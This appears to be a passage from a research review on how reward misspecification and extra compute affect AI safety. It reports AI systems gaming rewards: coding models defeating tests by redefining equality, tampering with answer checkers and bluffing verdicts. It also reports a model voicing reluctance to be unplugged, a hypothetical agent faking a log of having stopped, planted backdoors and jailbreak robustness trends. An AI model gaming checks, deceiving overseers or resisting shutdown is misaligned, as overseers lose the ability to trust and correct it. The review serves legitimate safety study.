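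More compute does increase the pressure if the agent uses it to search. Suppose it draws n policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In an invented example, half the policies have a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.6, and nearly all the others have 0.4 for both. One in a million exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0. The table gives averages over many searches.

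| Policies examined | Proxy reward | True value | Searches that end in the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | nearly 100% |

A developer with enough compute for 10 policies gets most of the benefit and almost none of the risk. The same example behaves similarly under the λ constraint. The true value rises from 0.50 to 0.56 at λ = 15, then falls to 0.08 at λ = 30.

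The average changes gradually in both versions, but a single search finds either an ordinary policy or the loophole, so a developer who keeps extending one search would see the behaviour change all at once. The main theorem implies neither pattern. It shows that, with too few bits, performance must fall below the threshold somewhere between the uninformed policy and the perfect optimiser, but not where or how quickly.

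### An earlier theorem about missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. A robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy, and limited resources force it to trade attributes against each other.

One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers' proxy is revenue plus quality, leaving out diversity and well-being because they are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and quality both start at 3 and the other two at 6.4, giving a true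 utility of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns usually ensure. The result is about eventual decline, and in their example the decline is smooth.

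The theorem covers only proxies that leave out an attribute. Sven Neth (*Against Proxy Optimization*, 2026) objected that a proxy could instead include every attribute in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and found that such proxies can fail too. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely if it weights the two wrongly.

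Cross and colleagues also show that a small error in the proxy can be enough to cause harm. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. The proxy values three of these correctly but gives the fourth, which makes two trains crash, a value of 1 instead of 0. With one common model of optimisation, the chance of a crash rises from 25% with no optimising power to 70% at power 10 and 99% at power 50. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case. The proxy is correct except that it slightly rewards a step on the way to the real goal, and the agent stays at that step permanently.

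These examples prove that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. An imperfect objective can also be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission matters depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. Marklund and colleagues prove a stronger result about likelihood, because their bound applies to every proxy with too few bits, but they need stronger assumptions.

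### Which assumptions carry the result

The assumption that rewards are independent matters most. People who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one, and a learned reward model can generalise from the first to the second. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. When each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, the formula is unchanged except that p becomes the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a group.

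They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a p of one in a million stays the same. But if a group contains a million outcomes that are each attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time. The 2.33 million bits of the simple case then shrink to about 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes, and the argument depends heavily on where they lie.

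A single safe outcome that is nearly always available has the same effect. For the grid, one such outcome might be that the agent stops and leaves the controls as they were. An objective that rewards this would take few bits to specify, but the agent would then be of little use. This could still go wrong if the objective depended only on the agent's observations, since a capable agent might produce a log showing that it had stopped while it kept acting.

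The theorem also assumes rather than proves that V₀ is well above V̄. In their later paper on the definition of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues call a baseline like V̄ "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. They had used such a baseline in an early version of the theorem paper, and they replace it with the value of a very simple random course of events that has no connection to what people want. In Minecraft, that might be a world of random blocks or of empty air, which loses the city the player has built but is still better than the worst city imaginable. When rewards are independent, as the theorem requires, both definitions give the average reward of an outcome, so the criticism affects how the theorem applies to the world but not whether the proof is valid.

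Their new definition also distinguishes degrees of catastrophe, which the threshold does not. If the designers set V† equal to V₀, a result only slightly worse than leaving the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic.

Real training judges actions as well as outcomes. Language models first learn to imitate text, which is a way of judging actions, and developers can also penalise particular steps. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but a trained system may not maximise its objective. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy the system with fixed parameters, so it no longer explicitly optimises a reward. It might still behave as if it did, and they leave open when such a system would be safe. The theorem is most relevant to an agent that searches for ways to raise a fixed score, such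 as the number of tests passed, and some trained agents show the pattern it describes.

### Correcting the objective along the way

The theorem assumes that the designers fix the proxy in advance, so it does not cover an agent that keeps learning about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues think such an agent should do better, since it could receive feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They have not proved that such learning would prevent catastrophe.

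The simple case suggests how much asking could help. The proxy needed millions of bits because it had to cover a million labels. If the agent could find out which label applied and then ask, the designers would only have to identify one safe outcome among those available, which takes about 7 bits. This works only if the agent asks before it acts and people can recognise a safe outcome when the agent describes it.

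Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction can work in their model. At fixed intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy, made up of the attributes that currently matter most, or switches it off. Utility improves at every step as long as those attributes matter strictly more than the rest and the robot does not waste resources. A robot that destroys a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue could do harm within any interval, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

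The proof also assumes a limit on how far the robot can change the world between corrections. If a faster machine doubles the robot's speed, people have to correct it twice as often to keep the same guarantee. The robot must also leave them able to correct it, although its proxy gives it no reason to.

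## Experiments that retrain agents with more capacity

Theorems about wrong objectives assume exact maximisation. Training only approximates this, so a real agent might never find the loopholes that a perfect one would use. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test. They trained neural networks of many sizes on flawed rewards and measured the true reward each one earned.

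### Nine flawed rewards

They used four simulations: cars on a highway, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, and one measured only part of the road. For each proxy, they varied the width and depth of the network, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and trained the networks on the proxy reward alone.

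| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall as networks grow? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
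| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. Four of these were phase transitions, in which the agent behaved differently past some size and the true reward dropped sharply.

The clearest case is a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and a neural network controls the acceleration of the self-driving ones. The intended goal is short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks let the self-driving car merge, which slows the highway traffic a little, whereas larger networks stop it on the ramp. In an invented example, ten cars all travel at 20 metres per second if the tenth merges. If the tenth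 stops on the ramp instead, the other nine travel at 25, and the average rises to 22.5 even though the tenth car's passenger never arrives.

In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day. Larger networks raised it earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public can see a reason for them, but the proxy left this out. Some people would prefer the larger networks' policy, so it is a failure only if one accepts the true reward.

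The diabetes case depends even more on that choice. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed the patient wants the cheapest treatment. With an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, they calculated that the larger networks' treatment cost more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses these environments as a benchmark but reverses the roles, so the proxy saves money and the patient's health suffers.

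Some flawed proxies did no damage. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

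Pan and colleagues tried three other ways of making an agent more capable. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, a flaw that had caused no harm when the networks were made larger. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

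### What the networks show about re-optimised programs

Each network was trained separately for its size, so each is a re-optimised program. The experiments therefore confirm that re-optimising for a larger budget can produce worse behaviour in practice, not only in models built to have this property. They are weaker evidence about where the bounded-optimal program changes.

Training may not find the best program a network can represent. Keeping a car stopped is a simple rule that even a very small network could presumably represent. If so, the small networks learned to merge because training missed this higher-scoring rule, and the harmful program may already have been the bounded-optimal one for their size. A better training method could then produce the same failure without a larger network.

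The experiment also tested too few sizes to locate a threshold precisely. A steep but continuous fall between two neighbouring sizes would look like a jump, although the change from merging to stopping suggests a real switch. The simulation also waits for the network to act, so a large network is not penalised for being slow, whereas it would be under Russell and Subramanian's definition.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose proxies that were wrong, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

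### Warning signs in the proxy

At the phase transitions, the proxy reward rose rapidly as the true reward dropped. A developer who saw only the proxy would probably have taken the change for good news, so an unexpectedly large improvement is a reason to inspect what an agent is doing. Inspection can also be needed without such an improvement, since finer control of acceleration harmed the true reward but hardly changed the proxy.

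Checking beforehand that the proxy and true rewards agree would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between them over 30 runs of an early version of each agent and 30 runs of the trained one. It was strongly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell. Of the examples examined, only the merge with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

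They then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors start from a smaller network that people have already judged acceptable. The detector compares a new network's choices with those the trusted network would make in the same situations, and gives larger differences a higher score. They measured how often a bad policy scored higher than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance.

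No detector worked well in every case. One that averaged the differences was right 89% of the time where the highway narrowed to a bottleneck, but only 55% of the time where the car stops on the ramp. Another, which used the range of the differences, was right 71% of the time in the ramp case and 88% for COVID-19, but only 57% where the proxy measured speed only near the merge. A difference from a trusted network is also an imperfect sign of harm, because a larger network that does the job better will act differently too.

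### Language models of different sizes

Later experiments use language models, which can cheat at programming tasks by tampering with the tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. One way to cheat was to return an object defined as equal to everything, so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its solutions, the one with 7 billion in 48% and the one with 14 billion in 65%.

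Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to support that. The rise was about 18 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and 17 between the last two, which fits a steady increase with the logarithm of size.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. Their models looked at an image and had to answer harmless questions but refuse dangerous ones. One reward was based only on the outcome and strongly favoured refusing, while another also compared the answer with a reference answer. A much larger model judged how many of the final responses exploited the reward.

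| Parameters | Outcome-only reward | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The decline is gradual and has almost stopped by 8 billion parameters under the outcome-only reward. Even at 32 billion, 54.9% of responses under that reward were worse than before reinforcement learning. The trend also depends on the training algorithm. Under an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion with DAPO, but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

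A plausible reason for the opposite trends is that the two kinds of cheating require different amounts of skill. Refusing everything is easy even for a small model, so a larger one mainly gets better at answering properly. Defeating a test by redefining equality takes some knowledge of programming, which the smallest model may lack. More capacity can move the best program towards cheating or away from it, depending on whether it improves cheating or honest work more.

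*SpecBench* (2026) supports the second possibility, though it compares existing coding models instead of retraining one at several sizes. More capable models had a smaller gap between passing the tests they could see and meeting the full specification. But the gap grew with the length of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. If people give stronger models longer tasks, the added length will widen the gap while the added capability narrows it.

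Agents can also become more capable and more exploitative together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with a weak model as the grader. Larger models scored better with a stronger panel of graders, but the share of the weak grader's newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

Model size is often not the main factor. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and the file that checks the answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and one of them had just 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated on 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters and one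 with 8 billion reached cheating rates of 80–90%, while another 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller models stayed below 20%.

When Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples and raised the share of cheating to between 5% and 20%, one of the 3-billion-parameter models that had mostly resisted reached a cheating rate of about 80%. Its size therefore did not explain its earlier good behaviour.

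A remedy tested at one model size can do harm at another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what happens when models with deliberately planted faults are trained to make their answers agree with one another. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, they reduced it in none, and it rose by 23% on average. However, in models with a planted tendency towards broadly harmful behaviour, the same methods suppressed the fault in every run at 70 billion. Each fault had only ten runs at this size, but the reversal for reward hacking is large.

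### More reinforcement learning

Developers can also train the same network with more compute. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. After this training, the models exploited flaws in their instructions or scoring 32% to 170% more often. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in others. Part of it may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Each pair gave only two data points, so the study could not show whether the change was sudden.

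The shift to cheating can happen quickly during training. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the share of solutions passing the full tests rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share passing the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The cheating rate stayed at or above 25% from around step 164.

The researchers found an earlier signal by asking the model about solutions that cheat: whether the solution really solved the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it got past the checker. The model's ability to answer all three passed their chosen threshold about 40 steps before sustained cheating began. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that scored high on these questions cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later.

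When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the full tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to the same questions showed that it could still explain the tricks as well as before, which a test of behaviour would have missed. After they restored the incomplete tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and tried to predict when cheating takes over, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions cheat. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Collecting more attempts per problem could make it happen sooner, probably because a rare trick is then more likely to appear and earn a reward.

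Their simulator tracks how rewarding correct and cheating solutions on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted the typical takeover point for a model with 4 billion with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating that point from five training runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%. So experiments on a smaller model can sometimes predict a rapid change in a larger one. The method requires samples from the larger model before training, a known form of cheating and a way to detect it, so it would not have predicted a trick that nobody was looking for.

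Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a threshold instead of fitting one. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm this and pays r. Nothing can confirm the answer "correct", so it always earns b, even for a buggy program. A model whose attempts to find a failing input succeed with probability p earns pr on average by trying and b by bluffing. Honesty should therefore win when

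pr/b > 1

This threshold has the same form as the crossover between programs A and B. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, including two code models, a set of logic puzzles and school mathematics problems where the model could say it did not know. Most runs well below the threshold ended in near-total bluffing, and no run above it did.

Here, agents with greater ability stayed more honest. On the harder logic puzzles, p started at 0.66. With a payoff that made pr/b equal to 0.92, three runs fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Three further runs began after training under a different reward had raised p to 0.77, which made pr/b about 1.07 at the same payoff. These runs stayed at least 67% honest.

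Early results can still mislead, because just above the threshold honesty first falls, almost to zero on code, and then recovers. Training on correct programs teaches the model to answer "correct", and at first this strengthens that answer on buggy programs too. Raising the reward for finding bugs does not fully solve the problem, since at pr/b = 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

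*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes runs in which models switch from cheating to honest solutions and then, late in training, back to cheating. Cheating returned sooner when the researchers let fewer correct solutions per step influence training. With easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly, while the other still went back to cheating.

The best evidence of smooth change comes from reward models, networks that learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score a language model's output. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as training moves a language model further from its starting point, the true reward first rises like the square root of the distance and then levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. In their formula the best achievable gain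 grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula fits their experiments closely, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement.

Collecting more data therefore does little to protect against heavy optimisation. When data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only as fast as log M, because faster growth risks lowering the true reward. These curves average over many prompts, so they could hide sudden changes on particular ones.

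### Resistance to attack

Safety properties other than reward hacking have their own trends with model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters by adding text that made them misclassify their input. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but in spam detection a roughly fiftyfold increase in size made one attack more successful. Using more compute for an attack raised its success rate smoothly.

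Training on examples of attacks made models more robust, and larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness. At every model size, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used their data to estimate how much compute it takes to bring the attack's success rate below 10%. The compute needed grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. Canale then trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several other faults. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while for risky stated preferences it grew with an exponent of 0.48. The result for sycophancy,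 telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. A planted fault that appeared only in response to a trigger was quick to remove if the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of five model sizes.

Extrapolating a smooth trend to much larger models can still give poor predictions. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, fits to small models underestimate how fast it will grow in large ones. Suppose the effort for a model of size N is N^0.5 + 0.001 × N^1.5. At sizes between 1 and 10, doubling the size multiplies the effort by about 1.4, because the second term adds very little. At a size of 100,000, doubling it multiplies the effort by about 2.8.

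## Experiments that give a trained model more compute

Users can give a trained model more inference compute without retraining it, for example by raising the limit on how many tokens it can write. Testers may have checked the model at a much lower limit than its users use, so it matters whether the test results still hold at the higher limit.

### Scores at larger token limits

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured how much ability testers miss by stopping a model early. The team ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), with limits ranging from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

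The main experiment tested six models, three successive ones each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when the record of their work grew too long, they summarised the older part and continued. For the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, the team reused earlier runs with feedback.

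| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain (percentage points) | Models still improving at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
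| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated attack) | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

"Still improving" means gaining at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The average gains depend partly on how far the limit rose. For Terminal-Bench, the new limit was only 1.4 times the usual one. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is close to the figure for FrontierMath. The FrontierMath average covers only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models.

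Passing a safety test at a small compute limit can be very weak evidence that a system is safe at a larger one. Suppose the safety property is that a system never breaks into a certain network, and the break-in takes 2 million tokens of work. If testers let the system write only 1 million tokens, it passes because it runs out before it gets in. It could pass a thousand such tests, and the testers still wouldn't know what it does with 2 million.

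Repeating short attempts is often a poor substitute for a long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a success if any of the ten was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long attempt did better until the total reached about 219,000 tokens, after which the ten short attempts did better. On FrontierMath, the crossover came at 9 to 10 million tokens, though three of the newer models still did better with one long attempt at the full limit.

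Newer models usually gained more from a large limit. The team counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks that allowed the comparison, and on some of them the extra tasks were mostly hard ones. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench, but they did not always use fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than the later ones generally did. A limit high enough to show everything an older model can do may be too low for a newer one, which complicates any rule that ties new safety tests to an increase in compute.

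These results cannot show a model getting worse with more tokens, because the team scored each attempt by its best answer so far. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The difference was largest on HealthBench, where models produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Tasks that longer reasoning makes worse

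Some game-playing programs choose worse moves when they search further, an effect called lookahead pathology. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to test whether language models have a similar weakness. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a set amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural version, they specified no amount, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

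In the simplest task, models had to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The right answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled version with code.

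The natural version is weaker evidence about budgets, because a model may write more as a result of already being confused. The controlled version avoids this problem, although models followed the requested length only loosely.

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected this.

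In the controlled version, the same model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose with longer reasoning, then fell, then recovered. A test of only a moderate and a very long reasoning budget would have missed the dip. The same could happen when testing search depths in Pearl's board-splitting game.

Gema and colleagues built or chose these tasks to expose failures, and models kept their high accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. But accuracy can also fall on tasks that weren't designed to expose failures. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents in which a higher effort setting lowered accuracy in most runs. The paper also notes that "reasoning effort" works through different mechanisms in different systems, so safety tests run at "high" effort on two systems may not use the same budget.

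### Safety behaviour at different reasoning lengths

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In one task, called Survival Instinct, Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about their developers unplugging them, for instance because the developers had built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being unplugged fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

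With no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any reluctance to be switched off. With a reasoning limit of 16,384 tokens, it often described such a reluctance, while doubting whether it was real. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of how the model would act if someone tried to switch it off. The researchers tried 15 safety-related tasks and singled out this one because its trend was clear, while most of the other trends were flat or noisy.

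Several models gave worse answers to questions about whether a model would accept changes to itself when reasoning was switched on, but further reasoning made little difference. For such a property, results from a test at one reasoning length might hold at longer ones, while results from a test with reasoning off would not.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports larger effects in a game where each player can keep some money or pay it into a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally. In a group of more than two, each player does better by keeping the money, though all do better if everyone pays. When a language model reasoned in five or six steps before choosing, its rate of cooperation dropped by about 60%. Cooperation did not recover with more steps, and at 15 steps the model cooperated only a third of the time. A safety test of the model's immediate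 choices would have badly overstated how often it cooperates after reasoning, but a test at six steps would have been a fair guide to its behaviour at 15.

Reasoning can also improve behaviour. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic dilemmas in which honesty had a disadvantage. Reasoning made models from several families more honest, at every size, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. The content of the reasoning often predicted the final answer poorly. Rewording the question or sampling again changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the moral choice therefore tends to move a model from deceptive answers towards its more stable, honest default.

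In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the share of safe answers rose with the length of reasoning. They further trained two models, of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, that could already reason for a requested number of tokens. The training rewarded safe answers and penalised missing the requested length. They then gave the models 60 requests designed to get round safety training, asking for 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens of reasoning, and used another model to judge the answers.

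Balaji and colleagues also reduced compute by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Cutting the usual 16 bits to 4 lowered the share of safe answers at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%. Cutting to 8 bits lowered it by only 3–7 percentage points, which is two to four requests out of 60 and could easily be noise. The 8-bit models run faster, so they can generate more reasoning tokens in the same time, and Balaji and colleagues argue that this makes up for the loss. In their example with the smaller model, though, the 8-bit version took 19 seconds and 2,048 tokens to be about as safe as the original was with 15 seconds and 1,024 tokens.

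Training may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Balaji and colleagues trained their models for safety at reasoning lengths drawn at random from 0 to 4,000 tokens, so the parameters suited every length they later tested. Most models' safety training is not spread so evenly across reasoning lengths. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports the opposite trend in two standard models given altered versions of logic questions. As reasoning increased from none to 4,096 tokens, a measure of lost alignment rose from 7.3% to 16.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 3.1% to 5.4% for one with 14 billion.

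### More computation for each token

A model that reasons for longer computes more tokens, but developers can also change how much computation each token gets. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has 32 layers. To save time, some systems add a small trained component that selects which layers each token skips.

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found that two layer-skipping systems were much less safe than the model they were built on. The full model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of the harmful requests in a test set called WildJailbreak, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth and 31.3% for DiffSkip.

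These comparisons don't separate the effect of a smaller budget from the effects of the added components. Li and Harris therefore left FlexiDepth unchanged but made it run the layers it would have skipped while it processed the request, while it generated the answer, or during both.

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful responses (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
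| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Restoring all the layers brought back the full model's safety. Restoring them only during reading did nearly as well on harmful requests but more than doubled the refusals of harmless ones, which a developer who checked only harmful requests would have missed.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time during reading, which adds the same amount of computation each time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 lowered the rate of harmful responses from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, restoring layer 32 left it unchanged, and restoring some other layers raised it. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 requests, so small differences between layers mean little, but the contrast between layers 20 and 32 is large. The amount of computation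 a token receives is therefore not enough to predict whether the response will be safe.

A small change in computation can reverse a model's answer. By layer 16, a simple statistical test on the model's internal state could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well. Yet in one case the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote one when it skipped that layer. Under a strict standard that required two automatic judges to agree, skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged.

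Li and Harris's own system, SafeDepth, uses feedback on whether whole responses are safe to learn which layers to skip. It reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak to 30.2%, still more than three times the full model's rate, with a quarter less computation than FlexiDepth. SafeDepth used less computation per token than the full model but more in total on these requests, because the full model usually refused briefly, in about 123 tokens instead of 252.

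### Best-of-N sampling

Reasoning length is hard to control exactly, but best-of-N sampling is a simple method with an exact budget. The language model draws N answers to the same question, a second program, usually a reward model, scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The language model's parameters never change, and doubling N doubles the number of answers it writes.

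As with an agent that searches through many policies, a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

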